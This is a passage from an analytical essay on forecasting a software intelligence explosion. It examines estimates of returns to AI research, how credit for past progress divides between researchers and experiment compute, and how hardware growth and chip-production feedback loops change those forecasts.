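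### Whether small experiments predict large results

If the amount of hardware is fixed, effective compute is the right measure of compute for experiments only if experiments can keep shrinking relative to the largest training run. After software efficiency doubles ten times, an experiment that began at 1% of the size of the largest run would have to remain informative at about 0.001%. Recent studies of past advances give some idea of how well results from small experiments hold at much larger scales.

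Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without particular improvements and measured how much compute each improvement saved. Most saved less than half the compute. Four later refinements to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, together helped about equally at every model size they tried, so small experiments can correctly measure the benefit of improvements like these.

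By contrast, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the design it replaced, was larger at harder performance targets. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that at the scale of 2023 training runs, switching from LSTMs to early Transformers increased efficiency by a factor of 352. A small experiment would have shown that the Transformer was better but greatly understated the gain. Researchers choosing among hundreds of ideas could easily pass over one like that, and they might never test an idea at a larger scale if it made small models worse.

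Small experiments have also led the field to a wrong conclusion. In 2020, OpenAI researchers derived a rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data. The rule worked well at the sizes tested but wasted more and more compute at larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023 the corrected rule made training 3.7 times as efficient. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models and partly to avoidable mistakes, such as not counting some of the models' parameters, so better-designed small experiments might have avoided some of it.

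The two improvements that depend on scale account for 88%, in logarithmic terms, of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. This favors counting near-frontier experiments, at least for the largest advances. But their models had fewer than 30 million parameters, so their estimates for 2023 are long extrapolations from small experiments. They also didn't test improvements in training data or anything introduced after 2023.

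The size of the experiments behind past advances is another clue. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 advances used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the computation in the papers that introduced them. (This is Peter Barnett, not Erdil's co-author Matthew Barnett.) About half of the advances could have been made with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2 in 2019. Nine needed a negligible amount, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same arithmetic, which can't give a different result at a larger scale.

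Among the remaining papers, the computation per paper grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). The largest training runs grew faster, so experiments didn't have to keep up with them fully. But the experiments did grow, whereas experiments at a fixed level of capability would have used less computation each year as software improved.

A rough calculation puts the trend between the two extremes. If software efficiency tripled each year and the physical compute used in the largest runs grew 4.5-fold, effective compute grew about 13.5-fold a year in the largest runs and about 7.6-fold in the published experiments. If the same relationship held with hardware fixed, each doubling of software efficiency would let a laboratory run about 17% more experiments (8% to 27%, given the uncertainty in Barnett's trend). In the example with r = 1.2, progress accelerates only if that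 increase is at least 59%.

This calculation could be wrong in either direction. Barnett counted only what successful papers reported, so the calculation omits failed attempts, work inside closed companies and many of the later, larger tests, which are the most likely to be near-frontier experiments. But researchers with more chips tend to run larger experiments whether or not they need to, and Barnett expects they would run smaller ones and stop them earlier if compute were scarce.

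Cunningham and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the dependence on scale. Companies may have found algorithms that work best in large runs because they were planning ever larger runs. A laboratory with fixed compute would have a reason to look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as some academic researchers already do.

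## Crediting past software progress to researchers or to compute

Forecasts of software progress on frozen hardware depend heavily on r, the returns to software research. Modelers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research input grew. But AI companies were hiring more researchers and buying more compute for experiments at the same time. A huge number of AI researchers could achieve a lot without new chips if human researchers deserve all the credit for past progress, but much less if much of that progress came from the extra compute.

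Suppose the number of researchers in a field, their experiment compute and their software efficiency all double every year for ten years. This record is equally consistent with researchers causing all the software progress, compute causing all of it, or each causing half. The difference matters once compute stops growing. If researchers caused all the progress, software efficiency keeps doubling every year as long as the number of researchers does. If each caused half, the number of researchers has to quadruple every year to maintain that pace. If compute caused all of it, adding researchers can't maintain the pace.

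Davidson acknowledges that it is very hard to attribute progress to compute or to researchers when both rise together. He adds that it is hard to separate compute for experiments from compute for training and running models.

More data of the same kind wouldn't help much. By Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb, if two series have a correlation of c, n observations are only as useful for telling their effects apart as n(1 − c²) observations of uncorrelated series. In a well-known dataset on US productivity, the correlation between productivity and the number of researchers is 0.974, so 67 years of data are only as useful as about three. The same rule applies to researchers and compute, so if their correlation were 0.99, a hundred observations would be only as useful as two.

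### What the 2024 estimates count as research input

Most later work on r starts from the estimates that Erdil and colleagues published in 2024. For four fields, their only data on progress was the average time efficiency took to double. They measured research input by counting the people who had published papers in each field.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Median r | 90% range |
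|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether logical conditions can all hold) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming (a method for problems such as scheduling) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

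The reinforcement learning figure measures how much practice a system needs, not how much compute.

Erdil and colleagues estimated a range for r by starting with a very broad guess, a 90% chance that r was between 0.03 and 37, and updating it on the single doubling time. For computer vision, the result is close to the 1.45 found by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of the number of authors. They warn that one data point per field is not enough to test whether the growth equation fits at all. The ranges therefore understate the real uncertainty.

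Measuring research input by counting authors credits researchers with all the progress. But the compute used for milestone deep learning models was doubling about every six months, according to research cited in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022). The 1.4 estimate for computer vision therefore includes whatever that growth contributed.

Erdil and colleagues had much better data for the chess program Stockfish, with 255 measurements of its efficiency. They also used a different input, the number of tests its developers ran each day on their shared testing platform. Each test is an experiment, so this estimate is closer to the returns to experiments than to people. The fitted r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Dividing the two average growth rates would have given 2.4, almost three times as much. Division is reliable when research input has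 grown steadily for a long time or when λ is large, and neither was true of Stockfish.

Later models sometimes apply these estimates to things other than what they measure. Eth and Davidson, and later Davidson and Houlden, started from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjusted it. GATE took its λ from the Stockfish estimate, which measures the returns to chess tests, and applied it to dollars of research spending.

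### Three values from the same growth rates

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated r in two ways. They first applied the 2024 method to counts of papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They then replaced papers with a combination of researchers and compute, using figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025:

- Compute grew at a rate of 1.3 a year, based on OpenAI's spending.
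- Labor grew at 0.85 a year, based on its staff numbers.
- Software efficiency grew at 1.1 a year, based on estimates for language models in general.

These are growth rates in natural logarithms. They mean that compute grew 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and software efficiency 3-fold.

The calculation also requires a value for α, the weight on compute. Ho and Whitfill assume that α equals compute's share of research spending, which should hold in a competitive market. In 2024, OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which makes the share 59%. When Ho and Whitfill counted only research staff, included stock compensation and used a broader definition of research, they got about 75%. They used the average of the two estimates, 67%.

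With a Cobb-Douglas function, research input then grew at 1.15 a year (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85). The same data give three different values, depending on the question.

| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How fast did software grow relative to the number of researchers? | 1.1 ÷ 0.85 | 1.3 |
| How fast did it grow relative to researchers and compute together? | 1.1 ÷ 1.15 | 0.96 |
| How fast would it grow relative to the number of researchers if compute stayed fixed? | 0.33 × 0.96 | 0.32 |

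The figure of 1.3 comes from crediting all past software progress to researchers. Over the period it covers, compute grew even faster than the number of researchers, so it is a fair guide to the future only if compute continues to do so.

The 0.96 is λ/β, which is r in the growth equation. It applies when researchers and experiments grow at the same rate. A value this close to 1 means progress would neither accelerate nor slow much.

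The 0.32 applies if hardware is frozen and better software doesn't let the company run more experiments. To keep software improving at a steady rate, the number of AI researchers would then have to grow about three times as fast as software efficiency. But the number the company can run grows only in proportion to software efficiency, so progress would slow.

Dividing by three lowers 0.96 to 0.32 and leaves all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1. Their central estimates based on paper counts fall to between about 0.4 and 0.6.

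This correction treats the number of papers as a measure of all research input, including compute. If the number of papers instead tracks the number of researchers, the estimates attribute all software progress to labor, as the 1.3 in the table does, and the correction should be larger. At OpenAI's growth rates, it would divide 1.3 by about four, giving 0.32.

Within Ho and Whitfill's range, a weight on compute of 59% gives 0.40 on frozen hardware, and 75% gives 0.23. The rate of software progress matters much more than this weight, because all three values are proportional to the rate. The next table keeps the growth of compute and labor the same and uses Epoch AI's 2026 best guess of tenfold a year for software progress, as well as the ends of its 80% interval.

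| Software progress per year | Labor gets all the credit | Labor and compute share it | Only labor grows afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 2.7 | 2.0 | 0.66 |
| 50-fold | 4.6 | 3.4 | 1.1 |

Software would have to improve more than 30-fold a year for the last column to reach 1. Replacing 3-fold annual progress with 10-fold only about doubles the estimates of r in this calculation, because r depends on the logarithm of annual progress. Epoch AI expects the same change to raise them "several-fold". The 10-fold figure may also reflect a recent speed-up, in which case it shouldn't be combined with input growth from earlier years.

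Progress could also be slower than the table shows. The 3-fold estimate comes from a statistical model that assumes all companies have equally good software at any given time. Whitfill has argued that without this assumption, the estimated growth rate could be as much as nine times lower, which would lower r by the same factor.

Ho and Whitfill list another problem, and correcting it would raise the estimate of r. Companies borrow ideas from academic research, where the number of researchers and the supply of compute probably grow more slowly. Including academia would lower the measured growth of research input, so each unit of that growth would account for more progress. Ideas also spread between fields. Language models use residual connections, a technique heavily inspired by computer vision research, which a count of language papers misses.

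### How the count of experiments changes the credit

The calculation so far counts experiments by physical compute. Counting them differently changes how much past progress compute can explain, as well as the condition for acceleration discussed in the previous section. The next table applies each count to OpenAI's growth rates, with α still at 0.67 and a Cobb-Douglas function.

| Experiments counted by | Growth rate of experiments in the past | λ/β | Value that must exceed 1 on frozen hardware |
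|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 1.3 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Effective compute | 2.4 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Near-frontier experiments | 0 | 3.9 | 1.3 |

If effective compute is the right measure, OpenAI's supply of experiments grew about 11-fold a year, because the company bought more chips and used them more efficiently. Software still improved only 3-fold a year, so the returns to research (r) must be low. If hardware were frozen, better software would keep increasing the supply of experiments, but r would be too low for progress to accelerate. Davidson's point that better software lets researchers run more experiments therefore supports acceleration less than it seems to, because a modeler who applies it to the future also has to apply it when estimating r from the past.

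The last row assumes that research compute grew as fast as the largest training runs, so the number of near-frontier experiments stayed the same. Growth in labor must then account for all the progress, despite its weight of only a third. Because the supply of these experiments was not growing anyway, freezing the hardware would remove no source of past progress, and progress would accelerate.

Of the three counts, only the near-frontier one allows an explosion with these figures, though skeptics often use it to argue against one. It also supports Davidson and Houlden's decision to lower r only from 4 to 3 to account for fixed experiment compute. If near-frontier experiments are the most valuable, as they argued, even that reduction may be too large.

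The result depends on labor being a fairly good substitute for near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between the two of about zero, which would mean that extra researchers contributed nothing and research input never grew. Steady progress would then imply that ideas weren't getting harder to find. Software would keep improving at its old pace if hardware were frozen.

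### Evidence from individual papers

Companies' total labor and compute rise together, but the mix of the two varies between research teams. In the same year, one team may have excellent researchers and few chips while another has weaker researchers and many chips. Besiroglu and colleagues used these differences to estimate the effects of labor and compute separately.

They collected 151 computer vision models from papers published between 2012 and 2021. For each model, they estimated its training compute and how much it improved on the earlier models that researchers used as a baseline. They measured labor by the quality of the authors, using a neural network they trained on about 49,000 machine-learning papers to predict citations and the standing of the journal or conference.

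In the combined data, 1% more compute was associated with 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more human capital with 0.28% to 0.30% faster progress. This puts the weight on compute at 0.34 to 0.37, about half the weight that Ho and Whitfill get from OpenAI's budget. The weight was about 0.3 for image classification and a little over 0.4 for object detection. Besiroglu and colleagues also say that their estimates of the elasticity of substitution support using a Cobb-Douglas function.

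With α at 0.35 and OpenAI's growth rates, λ/β would be about 1.1, and the value for frozen hardware would be about 0.7 instead of 0.32. That's still below 1, but moderately faster software progress would push it above 1. If software progress were tenfold a year, it would be about 1.5.

Several problems make this weight unreliable. Besiroglu and colleagues counted only the compute for the published model, not for the experiments that led to it. Part of the measured effect of compute is also the benefit of using a bigger model, which tends to score better even without a new idea. That benefit isn't software progress, and it may be large, since they cite an earlier finding that compute explains 71% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification. Their measure of human capital has no natural unit, and a different scale could change its estimated effect. Finally,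 small vision teams before 2022 may not resemble a company that trains language models on 100,000 chips.

### Progress that came from larger training runs

Some of what modelers call software progress may also have appeared only because companies trained larger models. If an algorithm saves a larger share of training compute in large runs than in small ones, measured efficiency keeps rising as runs grow, even if nobody discovers anything new.

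According to Epoch AI's account of experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, modern Transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16. A 30-fold increase in scale therefore raised the advantage about fourfold. If that relationship continued while the largest runs grew 4.5-fold a year, measured efficiency would rise about 1.9-fold a year without any new ideas.

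If the 3-fold annual progress in Ho and Whitfill's calculation includes this effect, research explains less than half of it in logarithmic terms. The value of r for frozen hardware then falls from 0.32 to about 0.14. With the near-frontier count, it falls from 1.3 to about 0.6, which removes the only case of acceleration. These figures are rough, because the experiments were tiny compared with real training runs and the effect may weaken at larger scales. Still, crediting research with progress that came from scale makes r too high, because that progress stops when scale stops growing.

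Epoch AI criticizes essentially all existing models for not treating the growth of training runs as a separate source of software progress. Some include compute for experiments, but Epoch AI knows of none that makes this distinction. Forethought addresses a related problem by lowering r from 3 to 1.7 to account for "no new scales of hardware". This allows for researchers finding fewer new ideas at a fixed scale, but not for some of the gains from old ideas also stopping.

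Whether an idea looks worth pursuing can also depend on the scale at which it is tested. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Epoch AI adds that training on human feedback and training models to reason might have looked like a waste of time if tried on a model as small as GPT-2. If such cases are common, the compute that made larger tests possible deserves more credit than its share of the budget suggests.

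An Epoch AI writer thinks a company with a fixed amount of hardware would struggle to find new algorithms that save a great deal of compute at its current scale, because if they were easy to find, people would have found them already. But the writer doesn't rule out that a very large number of excellent AI researchers could do it.

### Progress that came from better data

Better training data may explain much of the rest. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, DeepSeek-V3's software should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI cites the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of the gain came from data. Companies have moved from raw web text to text that they filter carefully or generate with AI, and they spend billions of dollars a year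 on data.

Data can explain better than scale why AI improved over the year before the post without much growth in training compute. But some studies that tried to exclude models trained on other models' output still found very fast progress, so data probably isn't the whole explanation.

None of the estimates of r includes data spending as an input. If data spending grew faster than labor and compute, the estimates are too high. Suppose data work accounts for a third of research input and grew fivefold a year, while OpenAI's researchers and compute divide the other two thirds as before. Then r, which is λ/β, falls from 0.96 to 0.84. But if AI systems can do the data work themselves, that third grows with the number of AI researchers even when the stock of chips is fixed. The value for frozen hardware then rises from 0.32 to 0.47, so in this example the prospects for progress on fixed compute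 improve even though r is lower.

Ho and Whitfill expect that an explosion could look less likely if data turns out to be the main source of progress. They acknowledge that AI might improve data too, for example by checking and filtering it, writing more varied problems or building better training environments. The example above depends entirely on how much of this AI can do without large experiments.

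Distillation, a common way to improve data, clearly needs compute, because developers train a small model to imitate a larger one that must be trained first. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it imitated and took 3% as much compute to train. That is a more than 30-fold gain in efficiency only if the larger model's training is left out. Distillation reproduces existing abilities with less compute, but it doesn't let a company go beyond its best model. Estimates of software progress that count these gains therefore overstate how fast the best systems would improve on frozen hardware.

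Returns to data may also be lower by the time AI can do all the research. A commenter on Epoch AI's post expected companies to have spent tens of billions of dollars by then on training environments covering every kind of office work. AI researchers would have only the remaining improvements to make. An r estimated from the years when companies were just starting to buy such data would therefore be too high.

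### Experiments that could separate the inputs

Historical data can't reliably divide the credit between researchers and compute, so Ho and Whitfill propose creating better data. Their most direct suggestion is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much each group improves software. The best researchers would then no longer get the most chips, so talent and compute would no longer be correlated.

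The effect of compute could be large enough to measure. Suppose one group has a tenth as much compute as another and the same number of equally good people. With a Cobb-Douglas function and λ = 1, it would improve software at 21% of the other group's pace if the weight on compute is 0.67, as OpenAI's budget suggests, or at 45% if the weight is 0.35, as the computer vision papers suggest. If λ is below 1, the gap would be smaller, so the experiment would also need teams of different sizes to separate the weight on compute from λ.

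Such an experiment would reveal less about ρ. A tenfold cut in compute has similar effects at ρ = 0 and ρ = −0.2, and people with a few months to adapt may find fewer ways to save compute than AI researchers would over a longer period. The groups would also have to keep their discoveries secret from each other, or the group with less compute could borrow the other's ideas.

Ho and Whitfill also suggest testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones, and measuring the effects of data and algorithms separately. Gundlach and colleagues' comparisons of algorithms and the University of Chicago team's small tests in Epoch AI's guest post are experiments of this kind. Both varied the algorithm or model size instead of the researchers' budget, so they provide evidence on whether small experiments are informative but don't measure how much researchers can achieve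 with less compute.

Cost limits experiments on whether past software progress came from researchers or from compute. According to Epoch AI, Gundlach and colleagues kept their models small because they were short of compute. Only a company that can afford a frontier training run can test whether a result holds at that scale, so Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments will settle the question.

They also mention a cheaper option, which is to look at who made past advances. If most came from companies with a lot of compute, regardless of who worked there, that would favor crediting compute. If the same people kept making advances as they moved between employers with very different amounts of compute, that would favor crediting researchers. But talented people tend to join companies with more chips, so this evidence would have some of the same problem as the growth rates.

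## Frozen hardware and growing compute

Several of the forecasts so far assume that a company never gets more chips, which no modeler expects. Davidson and Houlden call this assumption obviously conservative, but make it to isolate the software feedback loop. If hardware also grew, a simulation could produce rapid progress without showing whether better software alone was enough to cause it.

Assuming fixed hardware is also a fair approximation over a few months. Eth and Davidson asked whether the first AI able to automate its own development could lead to dramatically better AI within months. Toby Ord notes that modelers can treat compute as constant if it grows much more slowly than self-improving software does.

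Even over a year, hardware growth has a moderate effect on Davidson and Houlden's median forecast. In their model, doubling a company's hardware makes research about 1.5 times as fast, because the company can run more experiments and more AI researchers. If hardware grew 3.3-fold over the year, software would advance by about 5.3 years' worth of progress instead of 4.4. The additional chips would directly contribute about another half a year, for a total of 5.8. The true effect would be somewhat larger, because this calculation leaves out any gain in the AI researchers' ability from larger training runs.

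Davidson and Houlden also ran a version in which compute grows 4,096-fold over the five years before full automation and then stops. The chance of ten years of progress within one year rose from 17% to 32%. But they also raised the median r from 1.2 to 1.7 and raised the limit on software by three years' worth of progress, so the increase doesn't show the effect of compute alone.

### How fast compute is growing

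Cunningham and colleagues cite the 3.3-fold figure as an estimate of annual growth in the world's stock of AI chips. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that the number of AI chips produced doubles roughly every year. The two figures are consistent if the first measures computing power and each year's chips are about 1.65 times as powerful as the previous year's.

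A leading company's compute can grow faster than the world's supply for a while if the company takes a larger share of it. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year from 2022 to 2025. If OpenAI's compute spending tripled each year from the $50 billion planned for 2026, it would reach about $4 trillion in 2030, nearly 4% of today's world output. Spending growth will therefore have to slow unless AI earns enormous revenue by then.

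### Steady growth in hardware and software

Suppose AI does all the research in a laboratory whose hardware K grows at a constant rate g. The laboratory always divides its chips between experiments and AI researchers in the same proportions. It can run more AI researchers if it gets more chips or better software, so research labor is S × K, where S is software efficiency. If physical compute is the right measure of experiments, a Cobb-Douglas function gives

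research input = K^α × (S × K)^(1−α) = K × S^(1−α)

If software grows at rate s, research input therefore grows at g + (1−α)s. In the growth equation, steady software growth is r times the growth of research input, so

s = r × [g + (1−α)s]

s = rg / (1 − r(1−α))

This solution exists only if r(1−α) is below 1. With r = 1.2 and α = 0.5, s is 1.2g/0.4, or 3g. Hardware growth directly produces software growth of 1.2g. The better software lets the laboratory run more AI researchers, who add 60% of that growth, then 60% of that addition, and so on, for a total of 3g.

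If the laboratory needs experiments near the scale of its largest training run, and that run grows as fast as its hardware, the number of experiments it can run stays constant. More chips then help only by running more AI researchers. The equation becomes s = r(1−α)(g + s), which gives s = 1.5g.

These are growth rates in natural logarithms, so "3g" means software improves eightfold in the time hardware takes to double. With frozen hardware, g is 0 and software growth falls toward zero under both counts. If effective compute is the right measure, an r of 1.2 is enough for an explosion with or without new chips.

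The next table shows how long the two scenarios stay close. It uses the physical count with λ = 1 and software efficiency that initially doubles every six months. Each figure is the efficiency the laboratory reaches, starting from 1.

| Hardware growth | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 3.1 | 14 |
| 2-fold a year | 1.4 | 4.6 | 180 |
| 3.3-fold a year | 1.5 | 6.8 | 3,100 |

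Hardware growth makes almost no difference in the first three months, but after three years the frozen-hardware scenario understates software progress by a factor of more than 200, not counting the additional chips themselves.

In the last row, software's annual rate of improvement is 4-fold at the start, 11-fold after one year and 31-fold after three, and then levels off at 36-fold. For several years this would look like the start of an explosion. Ord warns that rising growth rates over a limited period don't show whether growth will keep accelerating.

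### Whether growing compute makes an explosion more likely

Analyses that assume frozen hardware sometimes end with the claim that an explosion must be even more likely than they suggest, because compute is growing exponentially. A critic on an online forum argued in 2026 that growing compute doesn't imply this.

The argument starts from effective compute, whose growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of hardware and software efficiency. An explosion requires that sum to keep rising. Hardware that grows at a constant rate adds a constant to the sum, so any lasting increase has to come from software. If software growth is already accelerating, an explosion happens without new chips, and if it is steady, steady hardware growth doesn't cause one. Steady hardware growth shortens every doubling of effective compute but doesn't affect whether the doublings keep getting shorter. The critic made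 an exception for hardware growth that accelerates because AI improves chips or makes more of them.

Software growth depends on hardware, because researchers need chips for experiments and AI researchers run on chips. The argument is therefore wrong to add the two growth rates as if they were independent. In the last example, software growth faded when hardware was fixed but accelerated for years when hardware grew.

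The conclusion about the long run still holds in that example, since software growth levels off at 3g. To check it for other values of ρ, put the same two inputs into a CES function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)(S × K)^ρ]^(1/ρ) = K × [α + (1−α)S^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Hardware comes out as a separate factor. At any given level of software, a laboratory with three times the hardware does research three times as fast, whatever the value of ρ. Growing hardware therefore takes software through the same sequence of improvements as frozen hardware, only sooner. With λ = 1, progress that would take T years on frozen hardware takes

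ln(1 + gT) / g

years if hardware grows at rate g. If software would reach infinite efficiency at some date on frozen hardware, it reaches it earlier with growing hardware. If it never would, growing hardware doesn't change that.

When ρ is below 0, growing compute raises the ceiling on research speed at rate g, and software growth eventually settles at rg. In the example, that is 1.2g, which is less than the 3g at ρ = 0, but growth does not fade to zero. The critic's conclusion still holds, because a ceiling that rises at a steady rate can support only steady growth.

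This depends on counting experiments by physical compute. If only near-frontier experiments count, their number again stays constant, so the ceiling doesn't rise. Software growth then fades even though the laboratory keeps buying chips, and effective compute eventually grows only about as fast as hardware.

The critic's rule has one exception. If ρ = 0 and r(1−α) is exactly 1, frozen hardware gives steady software growth, but growing hardware makes the growth rate rise exponentially. This is one of Ord's cases where growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. r(1−α) is unlikely to be exactly 1, but values near 1 matter in practice. With α = 0.5 and r = 1.8, it is 0.9, and software growth settles at 18g. If hardware doubled every year, software would eventually improve about 260,000-fold a year. By the critic's definition this isn't an explosion, because the growth rate stops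 rising.

Growing compute therefore makes an explosion much more likely if "explosion" means a certain amount of progress within a few years, but not if it means growth that accelerates forever. The next table shows how long the earlier laboratory, whose research labor suddenly increases a thousandfold, takes to improve its software by five orders of magnitude. It uses the formula with r = 2.

| ρ | Frozen hardware | Hardware grows 2-fold a year | Hardware grows 3.3-fold a year |
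|---|---|---|---|
| −0.43 | 90 years | 6.0 years | 3.9 years |
| −0.2 | 17 years | 3.7 years | 2.6 years |
| −0.1 | 3 years | 1.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 0 | 3 months | 2.8 months | 2.6 months |

The first row uses the elasticity from US manufacturing. On frozen hardware, its result differs by 73 years from the result at the low end of Davidson's preferred range. If hardware keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the difference is about 16 months. Hardware growth hardly changes the bottom row, because an explosion that fast ends before many new chips arrive.

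### Three kinds of intelligence explosion

In the models discussed so far, AI doesn't affect how fast hardware grows. But AI could speed up that growth. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops, in which AI writes better software, designs better chips, or runs the factories and robots that make chips. It defines three kinds of intelligence explosion by the loops each needs. A software explosion needs only better software, an "AI-technology" explosion also needs better chip designs, and a "full-stack" explosion needs greater chip production as well.

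They estimate how far each loop could go before reaching physical limits:

| Source of progress | Room for improvement, in orders of magnitude | Total with the sources above |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 13 | 13 |
| Chip technology | 6 | 19 |
| Chip production, using energy captured on Earth | 5 | 24 |
| Chip production, using all the sun's energy | 9 more | 33 |

The chip technology estimate comes from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At about ten erasures per operation, a chip at that limit could perform 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with about 10^13 today. Current kinds of chips seem able to achieve only about two of those six orders of magnitude of improvement. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate growth in chip production on Earth by multiplying a 100-fold increase in AI's share of electricity by a 3,000-fold increase in the energy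 people capture, mostly from solar power.

The software figure is the least certain. It is the middle of a range from 9 to 17, and Davidson and Houlden's later paper used 6 to 16. Human and economic constraints could also stop progress long before any physical limit.

If experiments need physical compute, a tenfold increase in hardware speeds up research more than a tenfold increase in software efficiency. With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, the hardware increase makes research ten times as fast, while the software increase makes it only 2.8 times as fast.

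Hardware takes much longer to improve, though. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time a feedback loop takes to complete one cycle. Redesigning the tools around an existing model can take seconds, and improving the main training process takes months. Replacing the most advanced machines for printing chip patterns could take decades. Chip production also depends on how quickly factories and power plants can be built. If the number of chips doubled every year and each used the same power, it would take about 17 years to use up the five orders of magnitude of growth in power available on Earth.

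In a toy model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, such delays can shrink without limit. Chip speeds double after two years, so the AI researchers who design the next chips think twice as fast and finish in one year, then in six months, and so on. Speeds become infinite after four years. Ord points out that this happens only because the generation time goes to zero. He considers it more plausible that growth would first speed up as AI replaced slow human work, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off near a limit.

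### Combining the loops

The software and hardware loops can produce an explosion together even if neither could alone. In the earlier steady-growth example, software grew at 3g, so research labor grew at 4g. If AI also supplies some of the labor for hardware research, with weight m in a Cobb-Douglas function, faster growth in research labor raises hardware growth, which raises software growth again. If returns to hardware research are h, this feedback adds 4 × h × m × g to hardware growth. When 4 × h × m exceeds 1, the feedback adds more growth than the growth that caused it, and both rates keep rising.

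GATE's default value for h is 5.2, so AI would need a weight of only about 5% in hardware research. The next table shows how limits on experiments change that threshold, again with r = 1.2 and α = 0.5.

| Role of experiments in software research | Growth of research labor on steady hardware | Weight AI needs in hardware research |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute, ρ = 0 | 4g | 4.8% |
| Near-frontier experiments, ρ = 0 | 2.5g | 7.7% |
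| Physical compute, ρ below 0 | 2.2g | 8.7% |
| Near-frontier experiments, ρ below 0 | g | 19% |

None of these four cases allows a software explosion on frozen hardware, but all of them allow a combined one. A shortage of experiment compute raises the threshold for an explosion, but the threshold can still be reached.

The 2026 simulation by Davidson and colleagues also needed only 5% automation outside software research. The match with the first row is partly a coincidence, because their model covers more sectors and adds an economic loop through research funding. Their general condition is that the technological and economic loops together must overcome diminishing returns.

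The economic loop could be strong. In an example from 80,000 Hours, a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run does a professional's work and could bring in $20 or even $200 an hour. Companies would then have reason to invest trillions of dollars in chip production.

Chips and research already feed back into each other. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that better chips power the tools engineers use to design chips. AI could change how much of the work of making the next generation comes from the current one, which m measures.

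The thresholds in the table show whether growth eventually accelerates, but not how soon. They assume that every hardware improvement immediately reaches all chips, not just new ones. GATE's value for h comes from decades in which the industry kept building larger factories, and it would be lower if returns to hardware research fell as chips approached physical limits.

### If the supply of chips slows

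A slowdown in compute growth would affect the published forecasts very differently. It wouldn't change Davidson and Houlden's main results, because their simulation already assumes that no new chips arrive. But it would delay the date when their simulation begins if companies need larger training runs before AI can do all the research.

Davidson's 2023 forecast depends much more on growth in compute. In the simple version of his model, takeoff lasts eight years, and growth in hardware and spending accounts for most of the progress. Takeoff would last about 13 years if hardware and spending grew half as fast, and about 30 years if they stopped growing.

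GATE would also predict slower automation, since fewer chips mean smaller training runs, fewer digital workers and less output to invest. Slower compute growth would push back METR's date of late 2032, which is based on compute growing at its current rate.

In the AI Futures Model, a slowdown would delay automated coding and lengthen the takeoff that follows, as in the December runs where automated coding arrived around 2040.

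The timing of a slowdown matters as much as its size. Suppose hardware grows 3.3-fold a year for two years after the thousandfold jump in research labor and then stops growing. At ρ = −0.2, the laboratory improves its software by five orders of magnitude in 2.8 years, only slightly longer than if hardware had kept growing. At ρ = −0.43, the same improvement takes 9.5 years instead of 3.9. The disagreement about how easily labor can replace compute therefore matters most if chip supply stops growing soon after AI takes over the research.

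## Checking the models against measured research speed-ups

Most of the models begin when AI can do all AI research. That hasn't happened yet, but AI already does enough of the work for companies to measure its effect. They measure four things: how much of the code AI writes, how much more code engineers produce, how much more research gets done, and how much faster AI improves as a result. One can be large while the next is small, because each also depends on other inputs, including compute for experiments.

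### From code to research

According to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, Anthropic says Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code the company published in May 2026, up from "low single-digits" before February 2025. This share doesn't measure speed, since Claude could write all the code without the work going any faster.

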